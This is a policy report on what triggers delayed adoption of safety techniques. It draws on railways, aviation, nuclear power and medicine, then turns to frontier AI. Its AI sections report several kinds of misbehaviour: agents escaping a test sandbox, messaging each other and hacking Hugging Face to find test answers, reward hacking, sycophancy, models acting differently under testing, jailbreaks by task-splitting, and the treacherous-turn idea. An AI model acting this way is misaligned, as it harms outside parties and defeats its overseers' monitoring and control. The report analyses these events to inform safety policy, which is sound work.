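# What triggers the delayed adoption of safety techniques, and which triggers exist for frontier AI

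## What delayed adoption means and how the cases are compared

Delayed adoption is the gap between when a technique first works and when most people who could use it do. For safety techniques (devices, procedures or methods whose main purpose is to prevent or limit harm), the gap has often lasted decades and then closed within a few years once circumstances changed. Accidents, laws, lawsuits, falling prices and stubborn individuals have all triggered adoption, in industries from railways to medicine. The companies that build the most capable AI systems also have safety techniques, some in daily use and some not, and it is an open question which of these triggers they face.

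The British Navy's slow adoption of citrus to treat scurvy is a well-documented case. In May 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind began comparing six treatments in twelve sailors with scurvy aboard the *Salisbury*, and citrus fruit worked far better than the rest. Lind published the result in 1753. *James Lind and scurvy* (Tröhler 2003, James Lind Library) reports that the Navy's medical board refused to supply sailors with fruit juice the next year. The Admiralty did not order lemon juice for the fleet until 1795. According to one story, the First Lord of the Admiralty asked to see a scurvy patient at Haslar, the naval hospital, two years later, and the staff could not find one.

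Each case has two intervals, a waiting time and a response time. The waiting time is the number of years from the first workable version of a technique to the driver that set off its adoption. A driver is a change in circumstances that gives an organisation a new reason or duty to adopt a technique it could already have used. The response time runs from the driver to near-complete adoption by the organisations it applied to.

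```
1747                                        1795           1797
 |--------- waiting time: 48 years ----------|-- 2 years ---|
Lind's trial                          Admiralty order    no patient


at Haslar
```

### Five drivers, and what must already hold

Five drivers recur in the historical cases:

- Catastrophic accidents. A disaster draws the attention of the public and of politicians to a danger they had tolerated.
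- Legal mandates. A legislature or regulator requires a technique, or a level of safety that only the technique can reach, by a date.
- Liability, together with insurance. Courts or statutes make a firm pay for the harm it causes, and an insurer that takes over the loss can set prices and conditions that favour the technique.
- Falling cost. The technique becomes cheaper, or starts to save money in other ways, until a firm that had rejected it on price changes its mind.
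- Internal champions. A person inside the organisation or profession pushes the technique through, using their own standing and effort.

None of these does much unless there is already a technique that works, someone able to supply it, and someone with the authority to require it. The automatic coupler, which joins American railway cars without a worker having to step between them, met these conditions one at a time. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* traces the device to Eli Janney, a dry goods clerk whose local foundries in Virginia could not make the castings. A Pittsburgh foundry took on the work in 1877 or 1878, which solved the supply problem. In 1887 the association of managers who bought and repaired the cars chose Janney's design as its standard, but could only recommend it. By 1888 fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had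 safety couplers. Freight cars passed constantly from one railroad to another, so each company had reason to wait for the rest. Congress had the authority to require couplers, and in 1893 it mandated them, along with air brakes, on freight cars in interstate traffic.

The condition that a technique works may not hold, because organisations also adopt ineffective techniques, and fast adoption is good only if the technique is sound. Doctors gave heart-attack patients lidocaine as a preventive for 25 years with no evidence that it helped, according to a study cited in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011).

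### Choosing the dates

Morris and his co-authors examined the often-repeated claim that research takes 17 years on average to reach clinical practice. They found 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but few were comparable, since one might measure from ethical approval and another from publication. One well-known source of the 17-year figure added up durations from separate studies of separate stages. One of those stages ranged from 6 to 13 years, so the total could be anywhere between 17 and 23 years. A comparison across industries risks the same problem, so each of the three dates needs a rule.

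The start date is the most disputable part of measuring a delay. Hektoen International, a journal of medical history, counts from Lind's scurvy trial and puts the Navy's delay at 48 years, while Tröhler counts from Lind's book and gets 42. The delay could also be counted from the first workable version of the remedy, which would make it far shorter. Lind knew that fresh fruit would not keep on a long cruise, so he recommended a concentrate made by heating the juice for several hours. The heat destroyed much of the vitamin C, and later observers could detect no benefit. In 1793 a fleet carrying juice preserved with alcohol reached Madras free of scurvy after nineteen weeks without a stop. If that voyage marks the first workable version, the delay was two years. Tröhler himself thinks the medical board did not act unreasonably for the first thirty of his 42 years.

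Patents are also a poor starting point for measuring waiting times. Janney patented a coupler in April 1868, but it failed. He patented a working version in April 1873, and a railway's test confirmed in 1874 that it worked. By 1887 the Patent Office had granted more than 4,000 coupler patents without checking whether the devices were practical. The later sections therefore measure waiting times from the first documented success in a trial or in service, rather than from a patent or first description. If a defect kept that first version out of ordinary use, as happened with the rob, they also give the date of the corrected version.

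Accidents, laws and court rulings have clear dates, but falling prices and campaigns are gradual. A falling cost is therefore dated to the year a markedly cheaper version went on sale, and a champion to the year the campaign began. Where several drivers overlap, the first binding law or order sets the date, because it leaves the least room for argument. This choice makes responses to mandates look faster. Gilbert Blane, physician to the fleet, urged lemon juice on the Admiralty from 1781, but it rejected the proposal, calling lemons "too expensive". His fourteen years of lobbying before the order of 1795 count as waiting time, so the response is recorded as taking two years, rather than sixteen from the start of his campaign.

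The response time ends when adoption is nearly complete, even if a legal deadline came earlier. Congress gave the railroads five years from March 1893 to fit couplers. By the middle of 1898 they had fitted 68 percent of the cars, and Congress extended the deadline to January 1900 and then by another eight months, so the response time was about seven years. Near-complete adoption here means roughly nine in ten of the users or machines that the driver applied to, where anyone counted them. Where nobody did, the measure is the nearest documented sign of adoption. For scurvy, that sign is the absence of a scurvy patient at Haslar hospital, which is fairly weak evidence. Blane gave firmer figures in 1815, when he reported that the hospital had received only two scurvy cases in the last four years of the Napoleonic Wars.

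The length of a delay also depends on whose adoption one counts. The order of 1795 bound only the Navy. British merchant ships got a similar rule in 1865, seventy years later, according to a passage from Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (2003) that a sailors' forum reproduces under the title *An interesting quote*. A rule for new cars leaves the old ones on the road, and few regulators demand a retrofit, the fitting of a technique to equipment already in use. The response time for new cars and the response time for all cars on the road can therefore differ by decades. Rear cameras, for example, first appeared in model year 2002 and became compulsory on new vehicles. Yet in *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), IIHS, a research institute that American insurers fund, expected them to reach just over half of all registered vehicles only by 2023. For a rule about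 new equipment, this report counts adoption in new equipment, and it counts the whole fleet only where the rule covers the whole fleet.

### The cases and their limits

The cases come from railways, aviation, factories, medicine and a few other industries whose records are good enough to date a first success, a driver and a spread. Because of that requirement, most of the cases are techniques that eventually spread. We therefore cannot use them to estimate how often a sound technique is never adopted, and a driver that appears in every success may have been just as common among the failures. *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (Geddes, 1990) showed how much such selection can matter by retesting the arguments of three highly regarded political science studies on cases picked without regard to the outcome. The conclusions changed each time.

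Medicine gives a rough idea of how many failures are missing. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a count in which only a quarter of prominent laboratory findings with clear promise for treatment or prevention had led to a clinical trial after twenty years. Those were findings, not finished techniques, so the figure may be higher for techniques that already work.

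The causes of adoption are harder to establish than the dates, because several drivers usually act together. An accident gives a campaigner an audience, the campaigner helps to get a law passed, and the law creates a market big enough for manufacturers to lower their prices. The coupler is again typical. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States* (Aldrich, 2001) describes a small group of regulators, workers and managers who campaigned for better couplers and brakes in the 1880s. The new equipment also raised productivity, and the railroads began to install it after 1888. In 1889 and 1890 a new federal commission published its first accident statistics, which made the danger to trainmen clear, and the law followed in 1893. *Invention & Technology* gives much more of the credit to Lorenzo Coffin, a farmer and part-time preacher who lobbied for the law for years. We can't tell from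 either account how many cars the railroads would have refitted if Congress had done nothing.

The fact that a driver came just before a burst of adoption is therefore weak evidence that it caused the burst. Comparisons in which one driver differs and much else stays the same are stronger evidence. The IIHS article compares safety features on American cars and reports that rear cameras, which the government mandated, and automatic emergency braking, which manufacturers voluntarily committed to, have spread faster than other features since those measures were announced. This comparison is still not conclusive, because regulators and manufacturers may have picked features that were already becoming cheap and popular.

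### Frontier AI and its safety techniques

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier" for general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies' models increasingly work as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running software, with little human help. Much of this work happens inside the companies themselves. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

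This report covers five groups of safety techniques, which have been adopted to very different degrees. Testing before release is the most established. A developer checks whether a new model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and uses the results to decide whether to release it and what precautions to take. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, describes such tests as "almost ubiquitous" but says their rigour varies greatly. A newer problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which makes a good result less reassuring.

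Developers also routinely guard against misuse by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by filtering inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues describe monitoring and intervention tools, which include these filters, as nearly ubiquitous among frontier systems, again with varying rigour. Attackers still consistently get past these safeguards. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, users can remove many of the safeguards.

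At least some developers monitor their AI agents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the usual arrangement, in which a second AI model reads the record of what an agent did and flags anything suspicious, and a person then judges the flagged cases. Because the monitor reads the record afterwards, it can detect sabotage but not block it. Companies test the monitor by planting invented records of bad behaviour and checking whether it flags them. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about their monitoring, and judged the published figures too limited for outsiders to assess it.

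The delay is more in using these techniques well than in having them. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives and accountability as well as better methods.

Outside audits are at an earlier stage. In a full audit, independent experts with access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider the top two not yet feasible. The closest thing to a trial run was in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the testing organisation METR access to their most capable internal models. METR notes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)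 that any company could have pulled out partway through without the public learning of it. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. The companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. As of early December 2026, regular outside audits are promised but not yet in place.

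Scalable oversight is still at the research stage. It covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided, often with help from other AI systems. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes three approaches. In debate, AI agents argue for and against a claim and a human judges the arguments, which may be easier than judging the work itself. Recursive reward modelling builds a hierarchy of models that score other models' work, with human judgement at the top. Process reward models score each step of the reasoning, not just the final answer. The evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where individual steps are often easy to check.

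The evidence for debate is thinner and still mostly theoretical, though experiments have begun to add to it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made a model less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly. An earlier study found that debate helped when skilled humans argued but not when GPT-4 did. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. Developers already use AI systems to check other AI systems' work, but nobody has verified that the checkers are trustworthy.

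Under the dating rule, the waiting time for scalable oversight has arguably not begun, because nobody has yet shown that it works on open-ended tasks at a developer's own scale. Until someone does, a driver could at most speed up the research. Audits at the first two levels are held back mostly by problems that a driver can reduce, namely access, standards and a shortage of auditors.

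## Catastrophic accidents: when a disaster leads to adoption and when it does not

The usual story about accidents is simple. People die, the public demands action, and the government orders a remedy that engineers had been offering for years. Some techniques did spread this way, but many disasters led to nothing of the kind. Several steps lie between an accident and adoption, and each of them can fail:

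1. The public and the authorities notice the event.
2. Someone identifies a cause that the authorities accept.
3. A workable remedy is already at hand.
4. Someone presents that remedy as the answer to the event.
5. An authority with power over the users acts.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later, and that concentrates the harm in a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at practically the same time. The last condition matters because an industry and its regulator usually know about a hazard long before anyone else and can keep it off the agenda. They lose that advantage when everyone finds out at once.

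Birkland also found that attention alone achieves little. In the United States, an organised group of seismologists and engineers used each earthquake to press for research and stronger buildings. No comparable group did this for hurricanes, and after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why the timing is so unpredictable. It describes three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems, often because of a crisis or an alarming statistic. The solution stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked on, sometimes for decades, until they look feasible and affordable. The politics stream includes the public mood, elections and the balance of interest groups. Major change becomes possible when the three come together, which Kingdon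 called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so someone, whom Kingdon called a policy entrepreneur, has to be ready to attach a solution to the current problem.

An accident directly changes only how much attention a problem gets. If no remedy exists yet, or the politics are hostile, the opportunity for adoption may pass before anyone can use it.

### The ground proximity warning system

In the early 1970s, mechanically sound airliners kept flying into the ground. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain, meaning that the crew has control of the aircraft but does not realise how close the ground is. The engineer Don Bateman led the development of the ground proximity warning system to prevent these crashes. The system measures the aircraft's height with a radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground, and calculates how fast that height is decreasing. If the aircraft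 is approaching the ground too quickly, the system warns the crew with a light and a sound.

Histories of the device focus mainly on two American crashes. On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were so absorbed in a faulty landing gear indicator that they let their aircraft descend into the Everglades near Miami. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, counted 101 deaths. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport near Washington when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The TWA aircraft already had a simple altitude horn. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'*, the horn sounded 100 feet above the ground and again six seconds later, just before impact. A device that tracked how fast the aircraft was approaching the ground could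 have sounded earlier.

On 24 December 1974, 23 days after the TWA crash, the FAA published a rule requiring the warning system on large jet and turboprop airliners. The airlines had until 1 December 1975 to comply.

No regulator could have developed a device, tested it and drafted a rule for a whole industry in 23 days, so much of the work must have come before the crash. The histories differ on how much. The Flight Safety Foundation's article credits TWA 514 with prompting calls to develop terrain warning systems. *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Young, 2025) instead credits Eastern 401 and other accidents, and says airlines had begun to install the device voluntarily before the FAA required it. The FAA's chronology, reproduced in the blog post *FAA History Lesson* (2007), supports the earlier start. On 17 July 1974 the agency announced a contract for a related system that uses ground radar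 to warn controllers when an aircraft is too low, and the chronology links the need for it to Eastern 401. Members of Congress were also pressing the FAA.

The device therefore already existed, some airlines were buying it, and the regulator had accepted that crews needed this kind of help. The TWA 514 crash probably turned a voluntary purchase into a requirement with a deadline. None of these accounts gives the number of aircraft that already carried the device in November 1974, so we can't tell how much of the later adoption would have happened without the crash.

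The official finding about the cause played no part in the order because it was published eleven months later, in November 1975. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the crew's decision to descend too early and traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures. Pilots and controllers had different ideas about who was responsible for keeping the aircraft above the mountains. The FAA could act on a pattern of similar crashes without this finding because the warning system works regardless of why the crew is too low.

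The confusion over procedures is an even clearer case of delay. According to the investigators, the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers misunderstood each other's terms, but had failed to resolve the problem in time. It revised the procedures after the crash. About five months after the crash, it also set up a voluntary hazard-reporting programme, which a few airlines already had.

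Airlines adopted the warning system quickly but not smoothly. Early units gave so many false alarms that pilots lost confidence in them. The FAA extended the deadline by six months because of technical problems, and some airlines still did not comply until the end of 1976. The response time was two years, and the waiting time was less than five, since the Flight Safety Foundation dates the system's development to the 1970s.

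Crashes into terrain then fell sharply among the airlines that had the device. In some of the crashes that still happened, pilots had ignored the warning or switched it off, which may be a result of ordering an immature product in a hurry. The early version also detected only the ground below, so it gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. Honeywell solved that problem in the 1990s with a version that compares the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain.

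The order also reached only part of the world's fleet. The FAA did not extend it to small commuter jets until 1978, and it had no power over most foreign airlines. Young cites a Dutch study of 156 crashes into terrain between 1988 and 1994, well over a decade after American airlines had fitted ground proximity warning equipment. In 75 percent of those crashes, the aircraft had none. This figure shows how much an accident's effect can depend on which authority responds. It doesn't prove how well the equipment works, since the study covered only aircraft that crashed.

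Other American transport examples of this pattern include collision avoidance systems on airliners and Positive Train Control, which brakes a train automatically. There are also exceptions. After TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, the FAA took twelve years to require a remedy for flammable fuel tanks, largely because of the cost.

### How often disasters change policy

Ground proximity warning is a success story, so to learn how often accidents lead to adoption, it is better to start with disasters and check what followed. Daniel Nohrstedt and colleagues (2021) did this for natural hazards in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, which compared 85 countries over eight years. They measured how many floods, storms, earthquakes and similar events struck each country, and how severe these were in deaths, economic losses and people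 affected. They then checked whether the countries that suffered more had made greater improvements to their policies for reducing disaster risk.

In general, countries that had suffered more disasters, or more severe ones, had not improved their policies more, once the researchers had allowed for national income, the type of hazard and how good each country's policies were at the start. The result held when they counted past disasters over four different periods and used several measures of policy. Countries with similar exposure still differed a good deal in how much they improved, so local conditions seem to matter more than the severity of the disasters.

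This is good evidence against the idea that disasters generally produce reform, but weaker evidence about safety technology. The policy scores came from governments' assessments of their own progress under a United Nations plan, and a government can give itself a better score without doing much. The scores also covered broad national policy, so they could miss a complete change in a single industry. A decision to move a town off a flood plain costs far more than a decision to put a device in a cockpit, and after a flood there is no manufacturer that a regulator can order to improve its product. Aviation also has most of what it needs to turn an accident into adoption before a crash happens, including permanent accident investigators, a regulator that can ground aircraft and a fairly small number of airlines to watch.

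*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. It found that some crises led to new agencies and new kinds of regulation, others led to modest adjustments, and the same event could have opposite effects in neighbouring countries. After the Fukushima accident, Germany hastened its exit from nuclear power while France kept its reactors. The book also compares one-off commissions of inquiry with permanent safety boards. A permanent board has staff and methods ready when a crisis comes, which makes it easier to agree on the cause. Many disasters don't lead to the adoption of safety techniques because people fail to reach that agreement.

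These are case studies, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. But like Nohrstedt and colleagues, they find that a disaster's severity is a poor predictor of the response. The history of nuclear power illustrates this.

### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, a cooling failure and a series of operator errors melted part of a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area. That December, the American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it has funded ever since. INPO sets standards for running plants, sends teams to inspect them and shares the results among its members, so the managers of a badly run plant have to answer to their peers.

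An industry seldom volunteers for oversight. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains that the nuclear utilities did so because they realised one more accident, at any company's plant, could finish them all. Each therefore had a direct interest in how well the others behaved. They could also act without waiting for a law, because together they controlled every plant that the new body had to oversee.

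Chernobyl was a far greater disaster. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, fallout spread across much of Europe, and Swedish workers detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Within five months, governments had agreed two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, one requiring countries to give early notice of a nuclear accident and the other covering assistance after one. The agency already had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member.

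Both conventions were adopted impressively fast, but neither required a safer reactor. Chernobyl had exposed the embarrassing lack of any general duty to warn neighbouring countries, and creating that duty required very little of governments. A treaty that obliged them to rebuild or retrofit their plants would surely have taken longer.

In March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. The accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but this time the members of the same international agency adopted only a non-binding action plan. Some national regulators went further. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered plants to prepare backup equipment for the loss of all power, and ordered plants with certain older designs to install stronger vents. Fukushima thus led to binding requirements from some national regulators, but not from the international agency.

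Three Mile Island also influenced the response to Chernobyl, a larger accident. When the world's nuclear operators wanted an international body of their own, they modelled the World Association of Nuclear Operators on INPO, which was created after Three Mile Island.

### The warning-shot argument

In debates about AI, the hoped-for focusing event is called a warning shot. It would make a larger future danger from AI credible to people who had doubted it. The worst dangers are abstract because no one has lived through a loss of control over a powerful AI system. Officials are reluctant to burden a valuable industry over something that sounds like science fiction. Proponents argue that a serious but survivable accident would change officials' minds, and that developers would then adopt the monitoring, testing and audits that specialists had already worked out, either by choice or because a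 government made them.

The chain suggests several reasons why a disaster might not lead to adoption. One is that nobody can establish what happened. Air accident investigators can examine wreckage and flight recorders, but an attack by an AI agent may look much like an attack by a person, and the developer holds most of the relevant records. Another is that there is no remedy to adopt. If an accident came from aims that a model had picked up in training, its developer could not install a safeguard against them within a year. Scalable oversight, which might help, is still at the research stage.

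An accident could instead lead governments to speed up work on AI. If it shows how dangerous an AI system is, it also shows how powerful the system is, and a government may decide that it needs such a system before its rivals have one.

The most pessimistic reply is that the first serious accident may be too large to learn from. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the possibility of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and pursues its own aims only once nobody can stop it. On this view, small accidents need not come first. The incidents of the last two years are some evidence against this, since models have misbehaved visibly while people could still stop them, but these incidents don't rule out a treacherous turn in more capable systems.

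### The incidents of 2025

In April 2025 users of OpenAI's ChatGPT noticed that an update had made it flatter them and agree with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) the company blamed several changes in training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and went ahead because the other results looked good. It then promised to add such a test and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for stopping a release.

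Every step of the chain was present here. Users noticed the problem at once, and the company that caused it also had the remedy, which took few resources, and the authority to act. The deaths of several chatbot users also led to new safeguards, though much of the pressure in those cases came from lawsuits.

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that attackers were using its coding agent to break into other organisations' systems. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), it attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-backed group that had aimed at roughly thirty targets and succeeded against a few. The attackers had got past the model's training by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be security testers. Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and improved its detection methods. These measures extended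 what Anthropic was already doing, and other developers did not have to adopt them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented AI accident so far happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that AI agents carried out from beginning to end, with more than 17,000 recorded events. By then the company had closed the weakness the agents used and called in the police, but it did not know whose model was responsible.

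On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert pointed to unusual activity, which staff connected to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated computer environment for running tests, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

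Attribution therefore succeeded, but only because OpenAI investigated itself and came forward. Hugging Face had considered two possibilities, a misused commercial model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download. If it had been an open-weight model, attribution might have failed.

OpenAI had also missed several chances to stop the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these events, and a longer technical report gives more detail. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the hacking test, but according to OpenAI, the staff on call advised against stopping the test. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the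 next day agents were back on the internet.

The people leading the response had not understood what the messages between agents meant. The FAA had also known about its confusing terminology for years before TWA 514. In both organisations someone had noticed a problem, but it became urgent only after outsiders were visibly harmed. Near misses do little to focus attention on a problem, even inside the firm where they happen.

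OpenAI gave two kinds of explanation for the incident. First, training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions, and they rarely gave up on a task, even a hopeless one. The hacking test had 898 tasks, of which 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. Second, OpenAI had not used safeguards it already had. It monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. When staff later ran the monitors on records of the incident, they concluded that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

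Outsiders have checked part of this account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. This is more scrutiny than most AI incidents get but far less than an air crash receives, and it took place by arrangement with the company being investigated. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour.

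The measures OpenAI adopted build closely on what it already had. By 26 August, about five weeks after admitting responsibility, it required reasoning monitors on all training and tests involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. A severe alert now pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI was also building stricter sandboxes and cutting research systems off from the internet. It had paused part of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

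This resembles the ground proximity case on a smaller scale. Some parts of the organisation already used the technique, and an accident made it compulsory for the rest. Near-complete adoption is harder to confirm, because the technical report describes the monitoring as still expanding towards all work in which models use tools. The figures on how well the monitoring performs are OpenAI's own.

There was no such ready remedy for the behaviour itself. OpenAI is changing its training so that agents stop when a task is impossible and distrust instructions from other agents. This research is unfinished, and nobody yet knows how reliably it will work on stronger models.

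### Other developers and governments

In the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two outside organisations that test models for OpenAI separately found that its models had reached the public internet when they should not have. These disclosures made it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake, but they did not create a common standard for containing models under test. Each developer still decides for itself how much monitoring such tests need.

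Some of the lessons companies drew from the attack would spread powerful AI more widely. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, and advised other defenders to have one ready. OpenAI concluded that security teams need models with strong hacking skills, and gave Hugging Face access to its programme for providing them. Both recommendations may be sensible, but they show that people can draw different lessons from the same accident.

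In Washington, the incident quickly became what Birkland calls a focusing event. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models. A second bill, from six members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent safety audits, according to a Reuters story that 凤凰网科技 relayed in Chinese in *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026). Bills this detailed, two days after an announcement, suggest that policy solutions were already available. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, an existing AI bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In September, senators from both parties demanded information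 from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*).

The politics stream was less favourable. In May, before the incident, President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI because he disliked the text, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The version he signed in June relied on voluntary cooperation. The same concern came up after the breach, at a Senate hearing on 30 September, where senators split over whether slowing AI down would hand the lead to China (Liu, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. This falls short of the acceleration that critics of the warning-shot argument fear, but it shows how rivalry can weaken the response.

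The voluntary White House accord of 29 September is the main national measure since the incident. It covers audits, internal controls and oversight by the companies' boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Stan reports that the companies have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. It is hard to say how much of this the breach caused, just as it is hard to say how much TWA 514 added to sales of warning systems. The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but the administration had been working on voluntary arrangements since at least the spring.

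The FAA could ban airliners without a warning system from carrying passengers. No American agency has so far used the Hugging Face incident to impose a comparable requirement on how developers contain and monitor their models during tests. Europe has binding rules on reporting serious AI incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

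## Legal mandates: how a requirement becomes working equipment

A legal mandate, unlike an accident, binds firms that would rather do nothing. It matters most when a technique is useful only once nearly everyone has it, because no firm gains by adopting it first.

A legal mandate becomes working equipment in six stages. First, legislators have to pass the statute, which opponents can delay for years. Engineers then have to write a technical standard that defines compliance, and rival designs or missing test data can keep them from agreeing. An authority has to certify products against the standard, which is slow if inspectors are few or every customer's equipment is different. Manufacturers have to supply enough units, although they may not want to invest before the standard is final. Users have to install them, which usually means taking working equipment out of service. Finally, someone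 has to enforce the deadline, which is hard if the penalty is too small to matter or so drastic that nobody dares to use it.

### The air brake on passenger and freight trains

Before power brakes, brakemen stopped an American freight train by climbing along the tops of the moving cars and turning a hand brake on each. George Westinghouse's air brake, introduced in 1869, let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. In the improved, automatic version, a pipe full of compressed air ran the length of the train and kept the brakes off. To stop, the engineer let air out of the pipe. The drop in pressure opened a valve on each car, which let air from a tank on that car apply the brakes. If the train broke in two, the air escaped and both halves braked by themselves.

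Railroads soon put the device on their passenger trains. Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, concludes that the change was virtually complete by 1877. In 1889, the first year with reliable national figures, more than 90 percent of passenger cars had the automatic brake, but fewer than 8 percent of freight cars did. The same companies owned both kinds of car, so ignorance of the technique can't explain the difference.

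Railroads were slow to fit air brakes to freight cars partly because the cars travelled over many companies' lines. The brake needs an unbroken pipe, so a single car without one cuts off every car behind it. If a railroad fitted brakes to its own freight cars, they would soon be scattered through trains of cars that had none. The country also had about a million freight cars to equip, compared with fewer than 26,000 passenger cars. Some western railroads, including the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe, fitted air brakes to freight cars earlier. They had steep mountain routes, and common ownership made it easier for them to act together.

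In the mid-1880s, the other companies lacked the common standard they needed. Inventors were offering rival brakes, some of which worked through chains or the couplers. The association of managers who bought and repaired the cars set up a committee to compare the brakes, and the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad hosted trials in 1886 and 1887.

The trials showed that Westinghouse's brake was not ready for long freight trains. Air drained only from the front of the pipe, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then ran into them. Late in 1887 Westinghouse fixed this with a larger pipe, which carried a pressure wave to the last car almost at once, and a new valve, which sent air from the pipe straight into each car's brake cylinder. Congress acted in 1893, 24 years after the first version of the brake but only six years after the first version that suited long freight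 trains.

The economic historian Albert Fishlow argued in 1966 that the railroads were right to delay adopting air brakes. He argued that air brakes raised productivity far less than other innovations of the time, such as steel rails, so a sensible manager would have spent the money elsewhere first. Usselman replies that this may be correct in hindsight but doesn't explain what the managers did. Their letters and trade journals show them arguing over whether faster freight trains would save money at all, so they could hardly have based their decisions on a calculation they didn't know how to make.

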